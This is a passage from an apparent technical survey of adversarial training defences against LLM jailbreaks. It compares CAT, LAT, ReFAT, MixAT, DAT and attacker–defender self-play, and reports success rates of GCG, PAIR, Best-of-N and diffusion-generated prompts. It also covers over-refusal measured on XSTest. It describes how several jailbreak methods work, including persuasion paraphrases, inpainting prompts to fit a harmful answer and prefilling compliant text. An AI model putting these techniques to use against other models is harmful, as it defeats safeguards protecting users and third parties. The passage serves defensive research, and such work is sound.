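GCG's success rate fell sharply on all five models, although none had seen a suffix during training. PAIR was again harder to defend against. CAT left its success rate unchanged on Phi-3-Mini and lowered it only slightly on Mistral. The apparently much better result for Zephyr, 10%, is unreliable, because Dékány and colleagues ran PAIR three times against the released version of that model and got 42.5%, 17.5% and 5%.

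Xhonneux and colleagues also repeated CAPO's fine-tuning without the perturbations, a comparison missing from the AdvPrompter and R2D2 experiments. GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by the same amount on Phi-3-Mini, so the protection came from the perturbations rather than from additional training on refusals. The search for perturbations doesn't have to be thorough, either. With one gradient step instead of ten, CAPO lowered GCG's success rate on Gemma by 62.5 points, at least as much as the full version did.

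MT-Bench scores dropped for every model, by 0.2 points for Llama 2 and 1.8 for Zephyr. The models also refused some of the simple harmless requests, and the R2D2 model did worst, answering only 42.5% of them. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and it also answered some harmful requests when they were phrased politely. Nearly all the harmful requests in its training were commands, so the model had partly learned to refuse commands.

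MMLU misses this kind of over-refusal because testers usually run it without the chat template, the markers that format a prompt as part of a conversation. When Xhonneux and colleagues added the template, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 exam questions, the CAT version of Zephyr refused 217, and the undefended Zephyr refused none. Dékány and colleagues found that the CAT version of Zephyr answered 51% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 99% for the undefended model.

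### Why embedding attacks might protect against token attacks

There is a simple argument for training on embeddings, but it doesn't quite work. Let *T* be the set of attacks that use real tokens and *C* the set of perturbations that the defender allows. If *C* contained all of *T*, then

$$\max_{a \in T} L \;\le\; \max_{a \in C} L ,$$

and a low loss on the worst perturbation would guarantee a low loss on the worst text.

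But *C* does not contain *T*. Two embeddings of equal length that point in unrelated directions are about 1.4 times that length apart, which is roughly 19 times the largest radius used on the 7-billion-parameter models. Swapping one token for another therefore usually moves the embedding far outside the allowed range, and adding a suffix isn't an allowed change. A larger radius would cover more of *T*, but Xhonneux and colleagues found that models trained with larger radii became less useful. If the radius is large enough, the perturbation can turn any request into any other, so a model that has to refuse under every perturbation would have to refuse every request.

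The radius also limits the protection the defence can guarantee against an attacker who has the weights, because that attacker can feed the model embeddings outside it directly. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran this attack without a size limit, it drove the loss to zero on every defended model.

So if the protection carries over to text, it must be because embedding attacks and text attacks do similar things inside the model. Both push it to start its reply by agreeing, and a model that has learned to resist one may also resist the other. Xhonneux and colleagues report that the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG rose and fell together across versions of Gemma, with a correlation of 0.99. Their p-value of 0.0075 is what one would get from only four models, so the evidence is weaker than the correlation suggests.

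In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) study a simplified model. They take the linear transformer that Fu and colleagues used to study suffix length and add a matrix that turns each worked example into an embedding. Training perturbs the embeddings by up to ε, while the attack at test time changes the original numbers. Fu and Wang prove an upper limit on the error under attack, and this limit falls as ε grows.

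The simple argument works in this setting because a matrix turns a small shift in the input into a small shift in the embedding, so a large enough radius covers the attack. Real tokens can't be shifted by small amounts, so the proof doesn't explain how the argument would carry over to them. The limit in the proof is lowest when the matrix stretches no direction too much or too little, so Fu and Wang changed CAT's loss to penalize uneven stretching. In their tests on six models and six attacks, this balanced robustness and usefulness better than CAT did.

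*SecPO* (2026) provides a counterexample from the related problem of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. It compared six versions of embedding perturbation with training on a fixed set of text attacks, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time after training on the text attacks, and between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time after training with the embedding perturbations. Perturbations may add nothing when a defender already has good text attacks to train on.

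### Perturbing deeper layers

Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the perturbation further into the model. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model into the layers before the perturbation, *f*, and the layers after it, *g*, and solve

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

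CAT's embedding attack is the case where *f* only looks up the embeddings. Deeper layers represent text in a more compressed and abstract form. Casper and colleagues reason that a small change there can cause a failure that would otherwise take a rare and hard-to-find input. They don't expect a real attacker to change activations, and some of the perturbed activations correspond to no possible input. They see searching beyond real inputs as an advantage, because developers never find all the inputs that cause failures, and the wider search may cover the effects of the inputs they missed.

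Choosing the layer and the size of the perturbation is difficult. The same radius means something different for embeddings than for layer 20, and Casper and colleagues found no principled way to set it. They tried many layers and settled on early ones, such as layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They did not test jailbreaks. For image classifiers, LAT improved the balance between ordinary accuracy and resistance to 18 unseen attacks by 68% more than input perturbations did, but for a text classifier the advantage was about 1%. In one of two experiments on removing hidden triggers from a language model, perturbing the embeddings worked better than LAT.

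Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied the method to jailbreaks in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. Their perturbations push the model towards a specific harmful answer, as CAT's do, rather than only away from the right one, as Casper and colleagues' did. They act on the embeddings and four layers at once, with a separate size limit for each layer. In one later version, used for comparison in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), the search for a perturbation takes 16 gradient steps.

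On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this training reduced GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 0.9%, but refusal training with toward and away losses and no perturbations reduced it to 3.9%. The perturbations made a clearer difference against PAIR, whose success rate rose from 8.9% to 14.3% with refusal training alone and fell to 3.3% with the perturbations. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of the harmful ones, and its MMLU score fell by 2.5 points. Since this training combined embedding and latent perturbations, these figures don't show how much perturbing the deeper layers contributed.

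LAT is also hard to reproduce. Dékány and colleagues used seven methods to attack the Llama-3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues released, and for 40% of the requests, at least one method succeeded. When they trained their own version with the public code, this rose to 67.5%. On Zephyr, the more robust of their two LAT versions scored 23% on MMLU, slightly worse than guessing. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the results depend heavily on the dataset, the layers and the perturbation size.

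Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) replaces the search with a fixed direction. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) compute this direction by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones. The result, called the refusal feature, acts as a signal that a request is harmful. GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human jailbreaks all weakened this signal, and restoring it stopped nearly all of the successful attacks. This is the best evidence that token attacks and internal perturbations work in similar ways. ReFAT removes the signal during training and teaches the model to refuse without it, which adds about half a forward pass per example. On Mistral-7B it reduced GCG's success rate from 64% to 17% and PAIR's from 70% to 22%, while CAT reduced them to 20% and 46%. The same tests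 on Llama-3-8B allow a rough comparison of perturbation depth. LAT did slightly better than CAT against GCG (9% against 12%) and slightly worse against PAIR (21% against 16%). The GCG attacks that still beat ReFAT often pushed the model into another language or into slang, unlike the text used to compute the signal.

### MixAT: perturbing paraphrases

CAT starts every search from a plain harmful request, so all its perturbed examples lie close to plain requests. That may be why PAIR, which moves far away from the original wording, often gets past it. In MixAT, Dékány and colleagues start half of the searches from a paraphrase. A language model rewrites the request using one of 40 persuasion strategies from PAP, and the ten gradient steps then perturb the embeddings of the rewritten text. The allowed set is

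$$\big\{\, x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon \,\big\},$$

where *R*(*x*) is the set of paraphrases of request *x*. The losses are the same kind as in CAT. Training Zephyr-7B took four hours on two A100s and cost about $11, including less than a dollar for the paraphrases.

The tests use 40 HarmBench requests, each asked in seven ways: the plain request, PAP, TAP, PAIR, the genetic AutoDAN, GCG and human jailbreaks. A request counts as broken if at least one of the seven gets a harmful answer. Different attacks break different requests, so this combined rate can be much higher than the best single attack's rate. For a CAT version of Qwen2.5-14B, PAIR alone broke 72.5% of the requests and the seven together broke 92.5%. Adding more attacks could raise the combined rate but not lower it. A 2026 comparison of these defences uses prompts from a diffusion model, but these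 tests include no such prompts.

The table shows the effect of each component on Zephyr-7B. In DualAT, each training batch uses either unperturbed paraphrases or perturbed plain requests.

| Training | PAP | TAP | PAIR | GCG | Human jailbreaks | At least one of seven | XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 85% | 97.5% | 85% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Paraphrases only | 2.5% | 5% | 15% | 55% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
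| Perturbations only (CAT) | 25% | 27.5% | 55% | 12.5% | 0% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| DualAT | 2.5% | 10% | 15% | 10% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 5% | 15% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with GCG strings | 0% | 2.5% | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

Training only on paraphrases protects well against the three attacks that rewrite the request, but poorly against GCG and human jailbreaks. Training only on perturbations has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Because each method protects where the other is weak, even DualAT fails on far fewer requests than either method alone.

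Perturbing the paraphrases themselves helps further. At the default settings, MixAT and DualAT differ by only three requests out of 40, but Dékány and colleagues also varied the share of training batches that used paraphrases, from 10% to 90%. Averaged over these nine settings, at least one attack succeeded on 14% of requests with MixAT and 38% with DualAT. Much of the gap comes from PAIR, which succeeded on an average of 1% of requests with MixAT and 23% with DualAT.

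The attacks also need updating as the model changes during training. When Dékány and colleagues generated all the training attacks in advance, against the original model, the at-least-one rate rose from 15% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 55% on Llama-3-8B. Adding GCG strings to a tenth of the training examples, again combined with perturbations, halved the rate on Zephyr but made training almost eight times as expensive.

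### What the mixture adds to training on generated prompts

These experiments include a test missing from the AdvPrompter paper, a new GCG search with the usual settings against models trained only on prompts from a generator. The next table compares training on paraphrases alone with MixAT on all six models.

| Model | GCG, undefended | GCG, paraphrases only | GCG, MixAT | XSTest answered, paraphrases only | XSTest answered, MixAT |
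|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 85% | 55% | 12.5% | 94% | 74% |
| Mistral-7B | 80% | 50% | 40% | 85% | 55% |
| Llama-3-8B | 47.5% | 52.5% | 22.5% | 84% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5% | 55% | 5% | 92% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 67.5% | 5% | 72% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 80% | 7.5% | 92% | 47% |

Training on paraphrases reduced GCG's success rate only on Zephyr and Mistral, which had complied with at least 80% of plain harmful requests before the training and so had the most to gain from any refusal training. It made no clear difference on the Llama and Qwen models, which already refused most plain requests. So for models with ordinary safety training, learning to refuse one generator's readable prompts gave essentially no protection against a white-box search. Another generator might do better, but PAP's 40 strategies are fairly varied, and training on them did protect most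 of these models against PAIR and TAP.

The perturbations provide the missing protection on five of the six models. On the sixth, Mistral, GCG still succeeded on 40% of the requests, and at least one attack succeeded on 52.5%. Even on the other models, GCG is usually the most effective attack against MixAT. Testing only with saved suffixes would have missed this. GCG suffixes optimised on three versions of Zephyr never worked on the MixAT version of Llama-3-8B, but a new GCG search using that model's own weights succeeded on 22.5% of the requests.

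MixAT also increases over-refusal. The share of XSTest prompts that MixAT models answered was 20 to 45 percentage points lower than for models trained on paraphrases alone, and three of the MixAT models answered fewer than half. These rates vary a lot between runs. Three Zephyr models trained with MixAT, differing only in random seed, answered 63%, 74% and 88% of the prompts.

Perturbing only paraphrases, and never plain requests, may keep the protection with less over-refusal. When Dékány and colleagues trained Zephyr this way, it answered 94% of the XSTest prompts, as many as with unperturbed paraphrases, and GCG's success rate was 2.5%. However, it complied with 7.5% of plain harmful requests, because it had never trained on any. Perturbing plain requests may teach a model to distrust short, direct questions, which would explain why CAT refuses so many harmless ones. But this was a single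 run, and results vary enough between seeds that this one could be due to chance.

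## Distributional adversarial training: separating two kinds of weakness

MixAT's paraphrases come from 40 persuasion strategies, but people can phrase a harmful request in many more ways. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) introduces distributional adversarial training (DAT), which replaces the paraphrases with prompts from a diffusion language model. Such a model can write a prompt to fit a given answer. Hu and colleagues also trained the same Llama3-8B model separately on the generated prompts alone and on embedding perturbations alone, so readers can see what each part contributes.

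### Two sources of error

Ideally, a defender would minimise the population robust risk,

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \tilde q}\Big[\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here *q̃* is the distribution of prompts *x* and harmful answers *y* in language as a whole, and δ is a perturbation of the prompt's embeddings. Real training falls short of this in two ways. It averages over a limited set of prompts instead of all of *q̃*, which Hu and colleagues call the data distribution approximation error. It also stops searching for δ after a few gradient steps, before reaching the true maximum, which they call the adversarial optimisation error.

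Continuous adversarial training (CAT) improves the search for attacks but doesn't change the set of training prompts, so a request that has been translated or put in the past tense may be far from anything the model trains on.

Hu and colleagues divide jailbreak prompts along the same line. A prompt is *data-specific* if it has a high probability under *q̃*, so that in ordinary language it would be a fairly likely thing to come before a harmful answer. Language models learn from much the same text, so such a prompt should work on many of them. A prompt is *model-specific* if

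$$\tilde q(x) < \tilde p_\theta(x),$$

where *p̃*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) is the corresponding probability under one particular model. Such a prompt exploits a quirk of that model and should rarely work on others. Hu and colleagues put GCG suffixes and the scrambled prompts of Best-of-N in this group. When they attacked Llama3-8B and tried the resulting prompts on five other models, the diffusion model's prompts transferred far more often than those of GCG or Best-of-N.

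### Writing a prompt to fit an answer

An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can sample an answer for a given prompt but not a prompt for a given answer. Finding such a prompt takes a search like GCG's.

A diffusion language model of the kind used here has learned to restore hidden tokens anywhere in a text, using the words on both sides of the gap. To write something new, it starts with every position hidden and fills them in over several rounds. Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, turned this ability into an attack that they call inpainting. They fix the text of a harmful answer, leave the space before it hidden, and let the model fill in a prompt. Because the model has learned the joint probability of prompts and answers, the result is approximately a sample from

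$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{p(x,y)}{p(y)} .$$

A prompt should therefore turn up about as often as it would come before that answer in the training text.

The attack uses neither the target's gradients nor its responses, so the same prompts can be used against any target. Lüdke and colleagues tried 100 prompts per request on ChatGPT-5, set to minimal reasoning. They got harmful answers to 53% of the requests, compared with 4% for GCG suffixes optimised on Llama 3. The prompts have about the same perplexity as harmless ones, so a perplexity filter would not stop them.

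These diffusion prompts differ from MixAT's paraphrases in kind as well as number. Lüdke and colleagues had an uncensored version of Llama 3 write 2,000 paraphrases of each request and tried them on the MixAT version of Llama-3-8B. The paraphrases succeeded on 20% of the requests, while 2,000 diffusion prompts succeeded on 88%. A diffusion prompt only has to lead to the answer, so it can stray further from the original request than a paraphrase can.

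### The combined objective

DAT runs CAT's search from each generated prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DAT}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim D,\; x \sim p_{\text{diff}}(x \mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\, \big(\log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}} \mid x+\delta)\big)\Big] + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} .$$

The expectation is over harmful answers *y* from a collection *D* and the prompts the diffusion model writes for them. The brackets contain CAT's away and toward losses. The last term, weighted by λ, measures how far the model's word probabilities on harmless UltraChat conversations have moved from the original model's. Removing δ gives the version trained on generated prompts alone. Keeping δ but replacing the generated prompts with the original requests gives CAT.

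For each of 100 HarmBench requests, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts, tried them on the target and kept the 16 that did best, for a total of 1,600 training prompts. They set effectively no limit on perturbation size, so only the number of gradient steps (20 for Llama3-8B) limited the search.

### What each part protects against

The tests use the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, so each percentage point is one request. Best-of-N had 1,000 tries per request, the diffusion model 1,024 and PAIR 20. In the column for plain requests, a request counts as a success if any of 1,000 sampled answers to its unchanged wording was harmful.

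| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Plain request | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| | Generated prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 54% |
| | Perturbations only (CAT) | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| | LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 44% |
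| | MixAT with GCG strings | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 46% |
| | DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 92% | 45% | 98% | 27% | 99% | 100% | 75% |
| | Perturbations only (CAT) | 9% | 14% | 11% | 0% | 92% | 93% | 54% |
| | MixAT with GCG strings | 5% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 39% |
| | DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 14% | 18% | 46% |

The two kinds of training differ most clearly against Best-of-N and the diffusion prompts. On Llama3-8B, training on generated prompts reduced Best-of-N's success rate only from 99% to 88%, while training on perturbations reduced it to zero. Against the diffusion prompts, training on perturbations reduced the success rate only from 98% to 88%, while training on generated prompts reduced it to 23%. With either kind of training alone, at least one attack succeeded on 88 of the 100 requests, though the two models were vulnerable to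 different attacks. Combining them reduced that number to 36.

GCG falls in between. Training on generated prompts alone cut its success rate from 39% to 20%, even though the generator writes ordinary text. A drop of 19 requests in 100 is unlikely to be chance. In Dékány and colleagues' experiments, training Llama-3-8B on paraphrases alone made no clear difference to GCG's success rate, so the choice of generator does seem to matter.

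The gain seems to have come from the model refusing harmful requests more firmly, which makes the refusal harder for a GCG suffix to overcome. The undefended model gave a harmful answer to 33 of the plain requests at least once in 1,000 samples, while the model trained on generated prompts did so for only four. Some of this is over-refusal, since the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered fell from 66% to 54%. Training on refusals of plain requests might have had much the same effect, but Hu and colleagues did not train a model that way for comparison.

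The 20% also depends on how strong the GCG run was. On undefended Llama3-8B, with the same 100 requests and a StrongREJECT judge, GCG had a 70% success rate in Lüdke and colleagues' tests and 59% in *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026). A run as strong as either would probably also have succeeded more often on the model trained on generated prompts.

Adding generated prompts to training that already includes perturbations brings no visible improvement against GCG, which succeeded on 4% of requests with CAT and 8% with DAT. That difference of four requests could easily be chance. DAT's advantage over CAT on Llama3-8B comes almost entirely from the diffusion prompts. The two runs also differed in learning rate, batch size and the weight on harmless conversations, so the prompts may not explain all of the advantage.

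MixAT's 77% needs explaining, because MixAT also trains on readable prompts. Its paraphrases may cover too narrow a range of prompts, as Lüdke and colleagues' paraphrasing test also suggests. This seems likelier than Hu and colleagues' suggestion that MixAT fails here because it relies on model-specific attacks such as GCG. Most of MixAT's training uses no GCG strings, and the model that writes its paraphrases doesn't adapt them to the target model.

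The high success rates of diffusion prompts depend heavily on the judge. Hu and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if StrongREJECT scored it above 0.5, and a lenient judge's mistakes add up over 1,024 tries. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) raised the threshold to 0.8 and allowed 512 tries. Its diffusion prompts succeeded on only about 16 of the same 100 requests to a CAT version of Llama3-8B, where Hu and colleagues had counted 88. Lüdke and colleagues found that switching to the HarmBench judge lowered the attack's success on MixAT from 88% to 45%. A stricter judge would presumably lower DAT's 32% as well, so DAT may keep its lead, but the lead could be much smaller than in the table.

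### How sharp is the distinction?

The results on Llama3-8B fit the two categories well, but a weakness can be more or less model-specific. GCG suffixes that Lüdke and colleagues optimised on Llama 3 succeeded on 70% of requests to that model and 72% of requests to Qwen 2.5 7B, which was not used in the search. The suffixes succeeded on 29% of requests to Phi 4 Mini and on none to the LAT and MixAT versions of Llama 3. *SALSA* (2026) trained a generator on suffixes optimised against Gemma-2, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, and its suffixes also worked on models outside that group. Gibberish suffixes evidently exploit some weaknesses that many models share.

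Best-of-N fits the category for a different reason. Its random prompts transfer badly to other models, but they also usually fail when resent to the same model. Part of their poor transfer therefore comes from luck and has little to do with quirks of the first model.

Readable jailbreaks, in turn, depend on the individual model more than the name "data-specific" implies. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, took small models pretrained on 25 different collections of text, with three training runs on each that differed only in the random seed. They gave all of them the same safety training, then measured how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. They compared pairs of models by correlating these rates:

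| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 |

Models pretrained on the same data are only slightly more alike in which jailbreaks work on them than models pretrained on different data. The difference should be much larger if the data determined which jailbreaks work. When a model was pretrained again on the same data, the template that had worked best was still the best in only 27% of pairs.

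Even so, the correlation between models that shared neither data nor run was high, at 0.779. The prompts that worked best on one model in such a pair worked about 92% as often on the other. This supports the practical side of Hu and colleagues' argument, that a defender can find many of a model's weaknesses without searching that model. It doesn't show that the weaknesses come from the text. All the models had the same architecture and safety training, and the 25 collections may resemble one another. The models also had at most a billion parameters, so larger ones could differ.

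### How many prompts, and which ones

Hu and colleagues varied the number of generated prompts per harmful request used in training. Diffusion prompts succeeded on 88% of the test requests after CAT, which uses no generated prompts, on 54% after training with one prompt per request, and on 22% with 16. The first prompt therefore accounts for a large part of the improvement. The share of XSTest prompts answered stayed around 40% throughout.

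The 22% doesn't match the 32% in the main results, although both models trained on 16 prompts per request. The model in this experiment answered somewhat fewer XSTest prompts, so it may have refused more requests of every kind. Akhondzadeh and colleagues got 15% when they tested the released DAT model. A difference of ten points between two methods on this test is therefore weak evidence on its own.

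Hu and colleagues take the improvement with more prompts as evidence that DAT is approaching the population risk. But the test prompts came from the same kind of generator as the training prompts. Training on more samples from a generator should help against further samples from it, whether or not its prompts resemble what people write.

A second experiment compared training on the 16 best of the 1,000 generated prompts with training on the 16 worst. At equal XSTest compliance, the attack succeeded on 22% of requests after training on the best prompts and on 61% after training on the worst. Training on a single good prompt per request also protected better than training on 16 bad ones.

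Hu and colleagues conclude that training needs data-specific prompts. However, both sets of prompts came from the same diffusion model and differed in how well they worked on the target. The bad prompts failed even against the undefended model, which already refused them or answered harmlessly, so it had little to learn from them. Choosing prompts by their success on one target also makes the training set more specific to that target, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that data-specificity is what matters.

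### The 2Mε bound

Hu and colleagues also prove a theorem about how much a defender can lose by training on generated prompts in place of real ones. It uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of prompts. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same prompt. Let ε be an upper limit on the average distance between the real prompts for a harmful answer and the diffusion model's prompts for it. If the loss always lies between −*M* and *M*, then

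$$\big|\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}(\theta) - \mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}(\theta)\big| \le 2M\varepsilon ,$$

where *R*<sub>diff</sub> is the average loss on the generated prompts.

As an example, let the loss be ½ when a prompt gets a harmful answer and −½ when it doesn't, so that *M* = ½ and the bound equals ε. Suppose the defended model answers 2% of the generated prompts harmfully. If ε is 0.1, it answers at most 12% of real prompts harmfully. If ε is 0.9, the limit is 92%, which is too high to be useful.

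The value of ε is unknown because computing it would require the true probability of every prompt that could come before a harmful answer, and researchers have only samples of text. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) faced the same problem with a similar bound for image classifiers. Because the distribution of real images is unknown, it checked the bound on artificial data drawn from normal distributions, where the distance has an exact formula.

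Nor is there much reason to expect ε to be small. One standard way to limit the total variation distance is Pinsker's inequality,

$$\text{TV} \le \sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}} ,$$

where *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up over the tokens of a text. To guarantee a distance of 0.1, the divergence for the whole prompt can be at most 0.02. For a 64-token prompt, that leaves about 0.0003 per token, an extremely close fit for any language model.

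There is indirect evidence that a better fit helps. Lüdke and colleagues compared three diffusion models trained on 0.58, 2.3 and 20 trillion tokens. The models' prompts succeeded on 5%, 80% and 88% of requests to the MixAT model, respectively. But the weakest model also started as an ordinary left-to-right model, which may have hurt it more than the shortage of data. The comparison shows which generator attacks better but doesn't give a value for ε.

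The theorem also describes a different procedure from the one Hu and colleagues used:

- It covers an average over everything the generator writes, while DAT trains on the best 1.6% of its prompts.
- It needs a bounded loss. Hu and colleagues point out that clipping the loss would ensure this, but DAT drops even the loss thresholds that CAT used.
- It assumes an exact maximum over δ. With no limit on the size of δ, a perturbation can turn any prompt into any other of the same length, so the exact maximum would be the same whichever prompt the search began from.

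DAT's results depend a great deal on which prompts it trains on, whereas the choice would hardly matter if the last point held in practice. The choice matters because 20 gradient steps do not get far from the starting prompt. This limited search, which the theorem leaves out, is probably why the generated prompts help.

Even a small ε would be weak evidence of robustness against a determined attacker. The population risk is an average weighted by how common each prompt is, but an attacker can choose a rare one. GCG suffixes have almost no probability in ordinary language, so a model could fail on all of them without noticeably raising the average.

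### A second test of the released models

In Hu and colleagues' own tests, the most successful attack on both DAT models was the generator that supplied the training prompts. On Llama3-8B, it succeeded on at least 32 of the 36 requests that any attack broke. DAT may protect better against unseen attacks than against the one it trained on, or the other attacks may have been weak.

For PAIR, it was largely the second. In October 2026, Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested the released DAT models on the same requests with a stronger implementation of PAIR. Their implementation succeeded on 70% and 92% of requests against the undefended models, compared with 30% and 45% for Hu and colleagues' version.

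| DAT model | Tested by | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Diffusion prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Hu and colleagues | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |
| | Akhondzadeh and colleagues | 2% | 38% | 0% | 15% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hu and colleagues | 5% | 0% | 2% | 14% | 18% |
| | Akhondzadeh and colleagues | 6% | 35% | 1% | 11% | 44% |

GCG and Best-of-N still had low success rates, while PAIR became the strongest attack on both models. DAT still did much better than LAT, against which at least one attack succeeded for 96% of requests in the same test. But PAIR's prompts are readable English, which a good sample of natural language ought to cover. Either the diffusion model's prompts miss much of what PAIR generates, or PAIR finds the remaining gaps by adapting to the target's replies.

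Akhondzadeh and colleagues then continued training the Qwen model with their own method, which collects attacks that succeed against the current model and trains it to respond to them as it would to the plain request. Two rounds reduced the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded from 44% to 1%. The training attacks included PAIR, GCG, Best-of-N and diffusion prompts, so this result doesn't show that the model resists attacks it wasn't trained on.

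DAT greatly increases over-refusal, though on Llama3-8B by no more than CAT does. Hu and colleagues found that the share of harmless XSTest prompts answered fell from 66% to 46% on Llama3-8B, and from 75% to 46% on Qwen2.5-14B. When they varied the strength of the training, DAT gave a better balance than CAT or MixAT at every setting, but they measured robustness here only with the diffusion prompts. Akhondzadeh and colleagues broke the Qwen results down by topic. The DAT version refused 76% of the harmless requests for definitions and 56% of the questions about historical events, while the undefended model refused none of either.

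When Akhondzadeh and colleagues sampled 100,000 answers to plain harmful requests, a single refusal made up more than 99% of the answers for both DAT models. They also tested answers that began with compliant text, which anyone running an open model can insert. After eight tokens of such text, the Qwen model no longer refused outright. It usually stopped early or repeated itself, and only occasionally gave a harmful answer. DAT had made the model very likely to open with one particular refusal, but had not taught it to refuse once it had started to comply.

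Hu and colleagues trained only two models, both small and from 2024, and trained just one of them, Llama3-8B, on generated prompts alone. The evidence separating the two kinds of training therefore comes from one model.

DAT's generator also stays the same throughout, so an attacker can improve it. Limbach and colleagues trained the diffusion model against each target, rewarding the prompts that drew the most harmful answers. Against the CAT version of Llama3-8B, this raised the attack's success rate from 12% to 57% on requests used in training and from 23% to 53% on other requests. They did not test the trained attack on a DAT model.

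## Training attacker and defender together: AdvGame, MAGIC and AdvGRPO

Most of the generators described so far stop learning before the defender's final training begins. This leaves the defender vulnerable to a generator that keeps training. In the AdvPrompter experiments, such a generator regained about a third of its former success. Three recent methods, AdvGame (December 2025), MAGIC (February 2026) and AdvGRPO (June 2026), use reinforcement learning to train the generator alongside the defender, so that new kinds of attack enter the training data as they appear.

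### The training loop

An attacker model rewrites a seed request, a defender model answers the rewritten prompt, and a judge model assesses the result. The attacker is rewarded for drawing out a harmful answer and the defender for giving a safe one, and training updates the weights of both. The cycle then repeats, so the attacker always faces a recent version of the defender. Markasserithodi and colleagues also alternated between attack and defence in CHASE, but in a few long rounds.

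Some of the seeds are harmless, which discourages blanket refusal. In AdvGame and MAGIC, the attacker also rewrites these, trying to make them look suspicious without changing what they ask for, and it wins if the defender refuses.

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a single model, Self-RedTeam, to play both attacker and defender. AdvGame and MAGIC build on this work but use two separate models. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), several of whom also developed AdvPrompter, introduced AdvGame in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks on request can't be a safe defender. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) add that the two roles pull the same weights in opposite directions.

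### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Liu and colleagues describe the contest as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_A,\; y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

Here π<sub>A</sub> is the attacker's strategy for choosing a prompt *x*, π<sub>D</sub> is the defender's strategy for choosing an answer *y*, and *r* is a reward model's score. Unsafe answers score below zero, and refusals score zero because they are safe but unhelpful. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

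Liu and colleagues prove that at such an equilibrium the defender is safe against every prompt. The defender could refuse everything and score zero, so its average score at equilibrium is at least zero. Its average on any single prompt must also be at least zero, because otherwise the attacker would gain by sending only that prompt, and the game would not be at equilibrium.

The result concerns the defender's average reward. A defender that earns 0.2 for 90% of its answers and −1 for the other 10%, which are harmful, still averages 0.08, and anyone who asks the same question ten times will probably get a harmful answer. Wen and colleagues point out this weakness and use a stricter concept, the subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender responds as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Every answer the defender might give must then earn the highest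 reward available for that prompt, because otherwise the defender could raise its average by replacing that answer with a better one. Since a safe refusal is always available, every answer it might give is safe.

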